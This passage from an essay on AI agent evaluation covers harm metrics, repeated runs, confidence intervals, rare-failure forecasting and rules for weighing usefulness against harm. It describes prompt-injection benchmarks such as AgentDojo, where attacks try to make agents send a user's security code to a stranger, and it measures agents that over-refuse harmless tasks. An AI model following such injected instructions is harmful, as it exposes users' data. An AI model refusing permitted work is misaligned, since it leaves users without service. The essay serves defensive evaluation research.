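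Agents also vary from one attempt to the next, which makes the second row hard to interpret. Search evaluators usually assume an engine returns the same list every time, as Diaz does. Suppose Agent A has a 3% chance of doing harm on every task, and the evaluator runs the same version twice. It will do harm on about 29 tasks only in the first run and on about 29 others only in the second. At α = 5, the second run scores about −0.15 against the first, even though the agent hasn't changed. Before using URisk on an agent, the evaluator should compare two runs of the baseline to see how negative the score gets by chance.

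The obvious response to a harmful baseline is to use one with no harm. Reductions are then impossible, and the formula simplifies to:

harm URisk = −(1 + α) × mean harm

At α = 5, Agent A scores −0.18 and Agent B scores −0.024, so A's score is 7.5 times as bad as B's, the same ratio as their harm rates. Changing α rescales every agent's score by the same factor, so it can't change their order. A zero-harm baseline therefore stops URisk from hiding harm, but it also turns URisk into the plain average that the evaluator was trying to improve on, and reporting the harm rate directly would be simpler.

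TRisk gives especially odd results with this baseline. The factor 1 + α cancels out, leaving the mean harm divided by its standard error. Agent A, with 30 harmful runs, gets −5.6, and Agent B, with 4, gets −2.0, right at the threshold. An agent with 3 harmful runs would get −1.7, and an evaluator might report that it posed no significant risk, even though one correct harm label is enough to show that its harm rate is above zero. A confidence interval for the rate would be more useful.

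### When to use averages and when to use worst cases

The best argument for averages is that they estimate total harm. If the tasks reflect real use, an agent's mean harm multiplied by the number of requests gives its expected total harm. Bennett and colleagues allow common queries to be given more weight, which would make this estimate more realistic. Worst-case measures don't account for how many people are affected. Leximin ranks an agent with one severe harm and 999 minor ones above an agent with two severe harms and no others, but someone responsible for all 1,000 users might reasonably choose the second.

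The worst observed result also tends to get worse as evaluators run more tasks, whereas the average doesn't change systematically with the size of the test. If an agent does severe harm once per 1,000 tasks on average, a test with 100 tasks has about a 10% chance of including such a case, a test with 1,000 has a 63% chance, and a test with 5,000 has a 99% chance. A developer could therefore improve an agent's worst result by testing it less. Comparing agents by their worst results is fair only if they attempted the same tasks the same number of times.

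The argument for looking at worst cases is strongest when harm is irreversible and nobody can say how many minor harms equal a severe one. Averaging requires that number, and a wrong guess can reverse the result, as it does for Agents A and B. Averages can also hide harm to a small group, such as the customers with a peanut allergy.

Diaz recommends pessimistic evaluation alongside the mean. For harms that are common, reversible and easy to price, such as a wrongly charged fee, the mean is probably enough. For harms such as lost medical records, counting by severity and comparing the most severe category first is easier to defend. Ranking harms against one another in this way doesn't settle whether avoiding harm should also take strict priority over usefulness.

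Labelling errors are a bigger problem for worst-case measures, because a single false alarm can decide the comparison. With the imperfect judge in the earlier example, most of the flags on Agent B's runs were false alarms, so leximin would mostly compare the judge's mistakes. But the worst cases are few enough to check by hand. An evaluator who reads the ten most severe runs from each agent will usually learn whether the harms are real and which tasks caused them, which neither the mean nor any of its replacements can show.

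## Harm that appears only in some runs

An evaluator can read the worst runs only if the test produced them. Agents often behave differently when they repeat a task, so a task that ended safely in the test may end in harm the next time. If an agent does harm in one out of every 250 runs of a task, an evaluator who runs the task once has a 99.6% chance of missing the harm, and one who runs it ten times still has a 96% chance.

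### Success in every run

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, defined pass^k ("pass hat k") as the chance that an agent succeeds in all k runs of a task, averaged over tasks. They contrasted it with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimates for that task are:

average success = c / n

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

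Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An agent that succeeds in nine runs out of ten has an average of 0.9, a pass@5 of 1 and a pass^5 of 126/252, or 0.5.

On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o had an average success rate of about 61%, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight runs of a task, was below 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others. GPT-5.5 shows the same pattern in *PhysicianBench* (2026), which tests agents on clinical work with health records. It completed 46.3% of tasks on one run and 28.0% on all three. With equal chances on every task, it would have completed about 10% on all three.

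Pass^k counts refusals as failures, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is dangerous. Consistency doesn't guarantee safety either, since an agent may do the same damage every time. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, therefore separates cases that a model always gets right from cases where it repeats the same wrong verdict.

To measure harm, the evaluator can use the same formula with harm labels. If s of the n runs were free of harm:

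chance of any harm in k runs = 1 − C(s, k) / C(n, k)

The value of k should reflect how people use the agent. For a customer who makes the same request every month, k = 12 gives the chance of at least one harm in a year.

### The worst of k runs

When runs are graded on a scale, the evaluator can take the lowest of k scores for each task and average those minimums. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) did this with 60 medical cases, each answered ten times. With pass-or-fail scores, the average of the minimums is the same as pass^k.

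The sampling method can change a worst-of-k score. Suppose a model gets 15 of 16 answers right. If the evaluator uses each answer once, the worst-of-16 score is 0. *CARM* (2026) instead draws answers with replacement, which can miss the wrong one and would give this model a score of (15/16)^16, or about 0.36. Drawing with replacement overestimates reliability on average, most of all when k is close to the number of answers collected.

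The best-known use of the worst of k is in HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, developed with 262 physicians. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), worst-case performance was a third lower than average. A drop of that size would take a model that averages 0.60, such as OpenAI's o3, to about 0.40. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes the test as a measure of how good a model's least helpful response is, so a low score may mean an incomplete answer rather than a dangerous one.

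Newer models have better averages. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 with extended reasoning scored 67.2%, compared with 59.8% for o3. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which uses only the mental-health conversations, the ten best models scored between 0.55 and 0.63, including GPT-5.5 at 0.62 and Claude Fable 5 at 0.59. Neither set of averages shows how bad the worst of several answers would be.

OpenAI also published error rates for high-stakes situations, which are closer to a measure of harm.

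| Model | Average HealthBench score | Errors in high-stakes situations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 67.2% | 0.4% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5 (main) | 54.3% | 1.8% |
| o4-mini | 50.1% | 11.2% |
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 20.6% |

Models with higher averages mostly made fewer of these errors, but o3 made almost twice as many as GPT-5 (main) even though its average was better. GPT-5 (main) and o4-mini also differ much more in errors than in average score.

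### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used those answers to estimate its chance of answering all four questions in a family four times each and getting all 16 answers right.

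| Model | One run | All four runs of one question | All 16 runs in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Average of the top five | 96.9% | 95.5% | 85.8% |

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try but averaged 86% when they had to be right all 16 times. Requiring four correct answers to the same question lowered their average by 1.4 points, and adding the three variants lowered it by almost ten more. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

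Failing one question was only weakly related to failing its variants. If the same is true of harm, a safe run is limited evidence that the agent would handle a slightly different request safely, and an evaluator with a fixed budget may learn more from rewording tasks than from repeating them.

This is indirect evidence about harm, though, because the questions didn't involve tools and errors such as miscounting mugs are harmless. The score also counts refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's result by 4.4 points. For agents, Kelly and colleagues cite Rabanser and colleagues as evidence that consistency between runs has improved more slowly than accuracy.

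### Two ways to reach a harm rate of 0.4%

Agent B caused harm in 4 of its 1,000 runs, with one run per task. Four tasks may always lead to harm and the other 996 never, or every task may have a 1 in 250 chance of harm on each run. The table gives the share of tasks that would show harm at least once in repeated runs under each explanation, and under one in between.

| Runs per task | 4 tasks, harmful every time | 40 tasks, harmful 1 time in 10 | All tasks, harmful 1 time in 250 |
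|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 4.0% | 33% |
| 250 | 0.4% | 4.0% | 63% |

The harm rate per run is 0.4% in every cell, so the evaluator can't use the average to tell the explanations apart, however many runs are added. To do that, the evaluator has to keep the results for each task.

The right fix depends on which explanation is true. If four tasks always go wrong, the developer can repair them or block the agent from attempting them. If any task can go wrong, the developer has no specific tasks to block, so the agent needs a check before every risky action.

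An evaluator can tell the two extremes apart without 9,000 more runs by rerunning only the four tasks that produced harm, ten times each. All 40 reruns would be harmful under the first explanation, and probably none would be under the last. These reruns shouldn't count toward the overall harm rate, because the evaluator chose the tasks for their harmful results.

### What 1,000 runs can establish

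Four harmful runs in 1,000 give an estimated harm rate of 0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 1.0%. If the true rate were at the lower limit, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing four or more harmful runs, and if it were at the upper limit, there would be the same chance of seeing four or fewer.

Agent C had no harmful runs. To find the highest rate compatible with that result, the evaluator can solve:

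(1 − rate)^1,000 = 0.05

The answer is about 0.3%. A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of runs. (This limit is one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval has an upper limit of about 0.37%.)

Agent A's 30 harmful runs give an interval of 2.0% to 4.3%, well above B's, so A almost certainly does harm more often than B. The data don't establish that C is safer than B. If the two were equally likely to do harm, each of the four harmful runs would be as likely to come from C as from B, and the chance of all four coming from the same agent would be 2 × (1/2)^4, or 12.5%.

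C also completed only half its tasks. If it took no action on the other 500, the test provides little evidence about how safely it acts, because finding no harm in 500 runs is compatible with a harm rate of up to 0.6%, which is higher than B's estimate.

All these intervals assume correct labels. The judge errors described earlier can easily be larger than the rates.

### Choosing the number of runs

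Before testing, the evaluator should decide what harm rate would be unacceptable and how many harmful runs to allow. For a limit of 0.1%, the table gives the number of runs needed to show, with 95% confidence, that an agent's harm rate is below the limit. The last column gives the chance that an agent with a true rate of 0.02% would pass.

| Harmful runs allowed | Runs needed | Chance that a 0.02% agent passes |
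|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 75% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 87% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 93% |

A test that allows no harmful runs needs the fewest runs, but it would reject almost half of all agents that are five times safer than required. Allowing two harmful runs rejects fewer of these agents and still keeps the risk of passing an agent at the limit to 5%. This works only if the evaluator fixes the number of runs in advance. Someone who keeps adding runs until the result looks acceptable will pass unsafe agents more often than the table shows.

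Comparing two agents takes more runs. The evaluator needs about 4,300 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 0.4% and 0.1%. Yao and colleagues paid about 61 cents per retail run in 2024, including the simulated customer. At that price the comparison would cost about $5,200, which many developers could afford, but each run of a longer task could cost far more.

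For severe harms, an acceptable rate might be one in a million. Showing that an agent meets that rate would take about three million runs without harm, more than any ordinary benchmark includes.

### Runs of the same task are not independent

The sample sizes above assume that each run is a separate piece of evidence, as it is when every run uses a different, randomly chosen task. Ten runs of one task tell the evaluator less about the agent's overall harm rate than one run of each of ten tasks. A standard correction is:

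effective number of runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. Suppose Agent B attempts 1,000 tasks ten times each and does harm in 40 of the 10,000 runs.

| Pattern of harm | ρ | Effective number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 tasks, every time | 1 | 1,000 |
| 40 tasks, 1 time in 10 | 0.10 | about 5,400 |
| All tasks, 1 time in 250 | 0 | 10,000 |

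Treating all 10,000 runs as independent would give an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%. In the first row, the correct interval is still 0.1% to 1.0%, because the repeats added no information about other tasks.

Kelly and colleagues avoid this mistake by resampling whole families of questions, instead of single answers, for most of their intervals. That method fails when a test finds no harm, because every resample also contains none and the interval has no width. Perfect scores caused the same problem, so for those they used the Wilson interval, which gives a lower limit of 97.3% for 136 successes out of 136. By the same formula, 136 tasks without harm would be compatible with a harm rate of up to 2.7%.

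Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, repeatedly sampled answers to about 90 safety prompts. Models that scored about the same when sampled a few times sometimes had quite different failure rates when sampled many times. Broadwater treats the samples as independent, but warns that this may make the uncertainty intervals too narrow.

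The comparison also varies both the number of samples and the temperature. The shallow test used three samples at temperature 0, the least random setting, while the deeper test added higher temperatures, so some of the extra failures may come from the temperature rather than the extra samples. Broadwater also counts gibberish as a failure, so these failure rates aren't harm rates. Still, the study is a good reason to test an agent at the settings it will run with in actual use.

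### Testing risky tasks more often

Evaluators can find more harm by choosing tasks where they expect it, but the resulting rate no longer describes ordinary use. Suppose requests to delete files make up 2% of real requests and half of a 1,000-task test. The agent does harm on 25 of the 500 deletion tasks and 1 of the 500 others, so its harm rate on the test is 2.6%. To estimate the rate in use, the evaluator has to weight each type of task by its real share:

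rate in use = 0.02 × 25/500 + 0.98 × 1/500 = 0.3%

Both figures are useful if the evaluator labels them clearly. The test provides good evidence about deletion requests, but about two thirds of the estimated harm in use comes from the other requests, and that part of the estimate is based on a single harmful run. If the aim is to estimate total harm, the evaluator should move some of the test runs back to ordinary tasks.

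An error rate can't be reweighted to reflect everyday use when nobody knows how common the chosen tasks are. Humanity's First Exam kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. A model that gets 2% of those questions wrong doesn't necessarily get 2% of everyday questions wrong.

Researchers can also make harmful answers more common without changing the tasks. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a form of importance sampling, steering a model towards harmful answers and then reweighting the results to estimate how often the original model would give them. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous, even in an evaluation. An agent connected to real email or payment systems should therefore be tested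 this way only in a sealed copy of those systems.

### Forecasting harm too rare to observe

A test with no harmful runs may still contain near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use them to predict the worst result in a much larger set of requests:

1. For each test prompt, estimate p, the probability that the model's answer shows the harmful behaviour. This may be tiny even if the model refused when tested once.
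2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line. With 1,000 test prompts, the highest score represents about the top 1 in 1,000. A forecast for 100,000 requests reads off the score that the line gives for 1 in 100,000.

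The researchers tested this on Claude models from 2024, using prompts that sought instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for misuse forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000.

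The method's risk estimates were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. It underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because a developer might release a model because of one.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which the researchers could calculate without generating any answers. In a smaller test closer to real use, they sampled at least 100 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the most dangerous prompt would succeed more than half the time. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test what happens when real requests differ in kind from the test prompts.

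In a later test, Schwarzer and Niekum took real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

A harmful output can appear in only some runs because a rare kind of request triggers it. If one prompt in 100 million gets past a model's refusals, a test of a million prompts will probably include none, but ten billion real requests will include about 100. The scores of ordinary prompts may show no sign of the problem, in which case no forecasting method that uses only those prompts can predict it.

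Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst results become easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, a password game and a grid with traps, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 to 60. On the toxic prompts, a version of the training that changes the model as little as possible typically reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.3 for one small model, which means the error itself fell by a little under half. A forecast that was badly wrong before training would therefore still be some way off afterwards.

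Neither study tested language-model agents that work through tools. An evaluator can't calculate such an agent's probability of harm from a fixed sentence, because that probability depends on what the tools return. Estimating it would take many complete runs of each task. With 1,000 tasks, 100 runs of each and the 2024 price of 61 cents per run, one forecast would cost about $61,000. Even 100 runs of a task would usually miss a harm that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

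## Combining usefulness and harm in one decision

Anyone choosing an agent has to weigh its harm rate, however uncertain, against its completion rate. Agent A completed 900 of its 1,000 runs and did harm in 30, B completed 850 and did harm in 4, and C completed 500 with no observed harm. Any of the three can rank first, depending on the rule for combining the two counts.

### Six rules and three agents

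A weighted sum charges each harmful run a fixed number of completions, w:

score = (completed runs − w × harmful runs) / all runs

A and B tie when 900 − 30w = 850 − 4w, which gives w = 50/26, or about 1.9. B and C tie when w = 350/4 = 87.5. A therefore leads if a harmful run offsets fewer than 1.9 completions, B leads if it offsets between 1.9 and 87.5, and C leads if it offsets more than 87.5. B's range is wide enough that two people who set w at 5 and 50 would both choose it. But the upper threshold depends on B's four harmful runs, and the confidence interval for B's harm rate runs from about 0.1% to 1.0%. As the rate increases across that interval, the threshold falls from more than 300 to about 35.

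A product multiplies the completion rate by the share of runs without harm. A per-run gate counts only completed, harmless runs as successes. Here the two rules give nearly the same scores because A and B did harm about as often in completed runs as in failed ones. If all 30 of A's harmful runs had been failures, the product would still be 0.873, but the gate would give 0.900 because failed runs already score zero.

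Under a cap, the evaluator rejects every agent whose harm rate is above a limit and picks the most useful of the rest. With a limit of 1%, the evaluator picks B. With a limit of 0.5%, the evaluator picks B if the limit applies to the observed harm rate, which is 0.4% for B, but picks C if it applies to the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval, which is about 0.9% for B and 0.3% for C.

A harm-first rule ranks agents by harm rate and uses completion only to break ties. It puts C ahead of B because C had four fewer harmful runs, a difference that could be due to chance, and it ignores the 350 extra tasks that B completed. An evaluator who counted B and C as tied on harm would choose B.

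The Pareto front is the set of agents that no other agent beats. One agent beats another if it does at least as well on both measures and better on at least one. All three agents are on the front, so it doesn't determine which one to choose.

| Rule | A | B | C | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion only | 0.900 | 0.850 | 0.500 | A |
| Weighted sum, w = 1 | 0.870 | 0.846 | 0.500 | A |
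| Weighted sum, w = 5 | 0.750 | 0.830 | 0.500 | B |
| Weighted sum, w = 100 | −2.100 | 0.450 | 0.500 | C |
| Product | 0.873 | 0.847 | 0.500 | A |
| Gate per run | 0.873 | 0.847 | 0.500 | A |
| Cap of 1% | rejected | 0.850 | 0.500 | B |
| Cap of 0.1% | rejected | rejected | 0.500 | C |
| Harm first | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0% | C |
| Pareto front | on it | on it | on it | none |

The gate sounds strict, but it is one of the mildest rules in the table. It charges a harmful run at most one completion, which is below the 1.9 needed to put B first. A would keep its lead until 53 of its completed runs were harmful, almost twice the actual number. (All these rules count harms equally. Severity weights would move the thresholds, since three of B's four harms were severe.)

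### Weights and limits in recommender research

Scalarization combines several objectives into one number. *Computer-aided multi-objective optimization in small molecule discovery*, a review of drug design methods, covers weighted sums, products of pass-or-fail checks, and a ratio in which one group divided a drug's predicted activity by its toxicity. Dividing completions by harmful runs in the same way gives 30 for A and 212.5 for B, and is undefined for C. An agent with 213 completions and one harmful run would narrowly beat B, although it completed a quarter as many tasks.

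Recommender researchers face similar choices when they balance accuracy against qualities such as diversity. *A survey on multi-objective recommender systems* (Jannach and Abdollahpouri, 2023) describes three options: maximize a weighted combination, maximize accuracy while keeping diversity above a minimum, or maximize diversity while keeping accuracy above a minimum. For agents, the cap on the harm rate sets a minimum on safety. Setting a minimum on usefulness instead would mean choosing the least harmful agent that completes enough tasks. If an airline needs at least 80% of requests completed, for example, that rule selects B.

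None of these set-ups supplies the weight or the limit. Jannach and Abdollahpouri consider it a main challenge in practice to decide on the right balance, partly because different parts of an organization may have to agree on it. Interests can conflict, as in their example of a hotel-booking site, where guests want a suitable room, hotel owners want customers to see their listings, and the site may earn more commission by recommending slightly more expensive hotels.

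A similar conflict can arise with agents, because the company that sets w may not bear the harm. A company that sells a customer-service agent benefits from every completed request, while its customers lose their records if the agent makes a serious mistake. The company may therefore set w, the penalty per harmful run, lower than its customers would.

Recommender systems commonly relax a condition when no option meets all of them. If a guest asks for a room under $100 within 5 kilometres of the city centre and none exists, some systems offer the closest match. That's sensible for a price limit, but it would be dangerous for an agent to relax a limit that protects someone's safety. If an agent can't find a safe snack for a customer with a peanut allergy, it should recommend nothing. An evaluator who records both kinds of limit as "constraints" can't tell whether an agent was right to relax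 one.

### Gates on a run and gates on a system

Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, use a gate per run to score agents that operate websites. Their 375 tasks cover three business applications and come with 3,057 policies, such as asking for confirmation before deleting a customer's record. The main metric is completion under policy (CuP):

CuP = tasks completed with no policy violation / all tasks

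They tested three publicly available agents.

| Agent | Completion rate | CuP | Share of completions within policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | 34% | 20% | 59% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% | 58% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 80% |

The gate lowered the average score from 24.3% to 15.0% but did not change the agents' ranking. Ranking them by the last column, the share of completions that were compliant, would have put WebVoyager first. Levy and colleagues explain that WebVoyager seldom got far enough into a task for the policies to apply, so its high share isn't evidence that it avoids violations.

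CuP also depends heavily on how many policies the benchmark's designers attach to each task. It fell from 18.2% on tasks with one active policy to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while the completion rate barely changed. An agent could therefore score 15% on one benchmark while an equally careful agent scores 10% on another.

The rule for scoring repeated attempts also matters. Levy and colleagues count a task as a success if any of three attempts succeeds, so an agent could apparently break a policy twice and still get credit for the third attempt. When they required all three attempts to succeed within policy, AgentWorkflowMemory scored 5%.

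CuP penalizes both excessive caution and recklessness, as Levy and colleagues intended, but it penalizes them equally. An agent that deletes the wrong record gets 0, and so does one that stops because it isn't sure which record to delete. If Agent A had declined the 27 tasks it completed harmfully, its score would still be 0.873.

A gate that scores harmful runs as 0 can reward risky attempts. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of completing a task safely and a 90% chance of failing and destroying data. Under the gate, trying scores 0.1 on average and declining scores 0. Under a weighted sum that adds 1 for a completion and subtracts 5 for a harmful run, trying scores 0.1 − 4.5 = −4.4 on average, so declining is much better.

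*SHIJIANBENCH* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies a gate to the whole system instead. It evaluates AI investment advisers in conversations with simulated investors, whose portfolios follow real Chinese fund prices from 2021 to 2026. An adviser that fails the compliance requirement scores 0 overall. Otherwise, its total is a weighted sum of investor outcomes, business value and advice quality, which covers accuracy and personalization. The published scores fit weights of 70%, 20% and 10%, respectively.

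| Adviser | Total | Quality of advice | Investor outcomes | Business value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 63.0 | 81.0 | 64.1 | 50.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.7 | 76.7 | 64.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 68.2 | 64.1 | 50.4 |
| Personalized rules (no language model) | 61.1 | 56.3 | 64.9 | 50.3 |

The adviser that followed fixed rules had the best investor outcomes but came fourth on the total because of quality of advice, the component with the smallest weight (10%). Quality of advice ranged from 15 to 81 across the advisers, whereas investor outcomes ranged only from 59 to 65. Quality of advice added 2.5 points to DeepSeek's lead over the fixed-rule adviser, and the other two components together reduced that lead by 0.6. A component with a small weight can therefore decide a ranking if the other scores hardly vary.

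Gong and colleagues tried several other weightings, and DeepSeek and Claude stayed in the top two. The rules would overtake DeepSeek only if the weight on quality of advice fell below about 2.4%, with the other two components keeping their relative weights. But it's unclear how much the better advice was worth to the simulated investors, whose outcomes were no better.

Every adviser passed the compliance gate, so the gate had no effect on the ranking. Passing doesn't show how close an adviser came to failing, and a gate that allows no violations is easier to pass on a short test. An agent with Agent B's harm rate has a 67% chance of completing 100 runs without harm, but only a 2% chance of completing 1,000. If the judge wrongly flags a single violation, a total of 63 could become 0.

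### Separate figures in AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports usefulness and harm separately. It tests agents against prompt injection in simulated email, banking, travel and workplace-chat accounts. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 test cases that pair a task with an attacker's goal, such as sending the user's security code to a stranger. For six of the ten models, the table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack, the share completed under attack, and the share of attacks that succeed.

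| Model | Completed, no attack | Completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.4% | 54.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9% | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| Command-R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

A different model leads each column. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus completed about the same share of tasks under attack, but attacks on GPT-4o succeeded four times as often. Completion under attack is supposed to exclude runs with harmful side effects, which would make it a per-run gate. But the exclusion doesn't seem to have worked fully. In another set of GPT-4o results, 57.7% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 50.1% of tasks. These add up to more than 100%, so some runs must have counted towards both figures.

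Four of the ten models are on the Pareto front for completion without an attack and attack success rate: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Command-R+. In a weighted sum of the two measures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads if the weight on successful attacks is below 0.51, Claude 3 Opus leads from there to about 4, and Command-R+ leads above that. GPT-3.5 Turbo doesn't lead at any weight, even though no model beats it on both measures.

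A weight of 4 penalizes a stolen security code more heavily than it may seem to, because the attack success rate covers only tasks that someone attacks. If attackers target one real task in 1,000, a weight of 4 means that one successful attack offsets about 4,000 completed tasks. Evaluators who weight attack results without considering how common attacks are can easily misjudge how heavily they are penalizing each successful attack.

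Command-R+'s low rate may also reflect limited ability more than caution. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that less capable models often fail to carry out the attacker's instructions even when the injection works. These are 2024 models, and newer ones can do well on both measures. In *CT0* (2026), which tests cybersecurity models on 32 AgentDojo tasks, Alias3-max completed 28 tasks and resisted all 64 attacks.

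The same study shows that separate figures for usefulness and harm can be enough to choose between two guards, without weighting one figure against the other. With no guard, the agent completed 23 of the 32 ordinary tasks, and 16 of the 64 attacks succeeded. One guard reduced successful attacks to 4 but also reduced completed tasks to 13. Another guard was better on both measures, with 2 successful attacks and 22 completed tasks. Someone who saw only the attack figures would think the two guards were nearly equal.

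Sometimes evaluators can't avoid choosing how to weigh harm against usefulness. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) compares two ways of training a small Llama model on AgentDojo's easiest tasks. One version completed 31.8% of tasks under attack, and 0.9% of attacks succeeded. The other completed 28.2%, and no attacks succeeded. The percentages are consistent with 330 test cases, which would mean the first version completed 12 more tasks but allowed three more successful attacks. The first version is better if preventing one successful attack is worth fewer than four completed tasks, and the second is better if it is worth more. A product or a gate would favour the first version, and a harm-first rule would favour the second. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, so more runs might settle the question better than debating the weight.

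### Whether safety belongs in an average

Rabanser and colleagues measure agents on consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, but average only the first three into their overall reliability score. Their safety score is:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. The average excludes safety because serious violations are rare, so averaging would hide them. One example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%.

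An agent that causes a catastrophe in one of every hundred tasks would have a safety score of 0.99. If it scored 0.80 on the other three measures, its average across all four would be 0.8475, compared with 0.85 for an agent that did no harm. An improvement of 0.01 in consistency would make up the difference, so equal weights, though they look neutral, would give the catastrophes very little influence on the result.

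The safety score has a milder version of the same problem. If we count minor harms as low severity and severe harms as high severity, Agent A scores 0.992 and Agent B scores 0.997. Four minor harms count as much as one severe harm, so a developer could offset a new severe harm by preventing four minor ones.

Rabanser and colleagues also report severity separately, as 1 minus the average severity among violating tasks. This score can fall when an agent improves. Agent A, with 29 minor harms and one severe harm, scores 0.725. If a developer prevented all 29 minor harms, the severity score would drop to 0, while the combined safety score would rise from 0.992 to 0.999. Rabanser and colleagues want to treat any deterioration in their safety metrics as a hard constraint. That policy would block this clear improvement if it were applied to the severity score.

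Their case for keeping safety out of the average is still convincing. They suggest that organizations set minimum safety thresholds before moving an agent from a pilot into regular use, which amounts to a cap. The organization then has to choose and defend the thresholds, and a good consistency score can't make up for failing to meet them.

### Agents that refuse

Suppose a fourth agent, D, refuses every task, so it completes nothing and does no observed harm. A harm-only score ties D with C and ranks both ahead of A and B. A harm-first rule breaks that tie by completions, so D ranks second, behind C. With a weighted sum, D scores 0, which is higher than A's score if each harmful run cancels out more than 30 completions, and higher than B's if it cancels out more than 212.5.

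A Pareto front leaves D out because C completed more tasks than D and did no more harm. But if C had caused a single harm, D would be on the front as the least harmful agent, so evaluators who use a front should also set a minimum completion rate.

Real safeguards can have a smaller version of D's problem. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. In 20 banking test cases for each of two current models, no attack succeeded even without the gateway. The gateway's strict setting cut completion of ordinary tasks from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate payment to someone the user hadn't paid before. A harm-only score would be the same with or without the gateway, and a tie-break on utility would favour removing it.

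Removing the gateway could be a mistake, though, because the tie on harm is weak evidence that the two set-ups are equally safe. No successes in 20 attacks is compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%, and the gateway did block seven tool calls that would have helped the attacker.

To measure over-refusal, an evaluator needs tasks that the agent ought to complete:

over-refusal rate = harmless tasks refused / all harmless tasks

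Suppose 50 of the 1,000 tasks in the running example are requests that any agent should refuse, and C refused those 50 and 450 others. Its over-refusal rate is 450/950, or 47%. The ordinary completion rate counts all 500 refusals as failures, including the 50 correct ones. An evaluator can fix this by counting refusal as success on those 50 tasks, which raises C's success rate from 50% to 55%.

The harmless tasks should include some that resemble harmful ones, since an agent may handle a simple calendar request perfectly and still refuse a legitimate question about viruses. The evaluator should also record whether the agent refused outright, asked a question or tried and failed. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests a defence that presents retrieved text to an agent as images, reports no successful attacks under its default instructions. But the agents often put off financial actions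 when the request left out details. A completion rate scores the agent 0 whether it asks how much to pay, which is sensible, or drops the payment without telling the user, which could cause a missed bill.

### Training on the combined score

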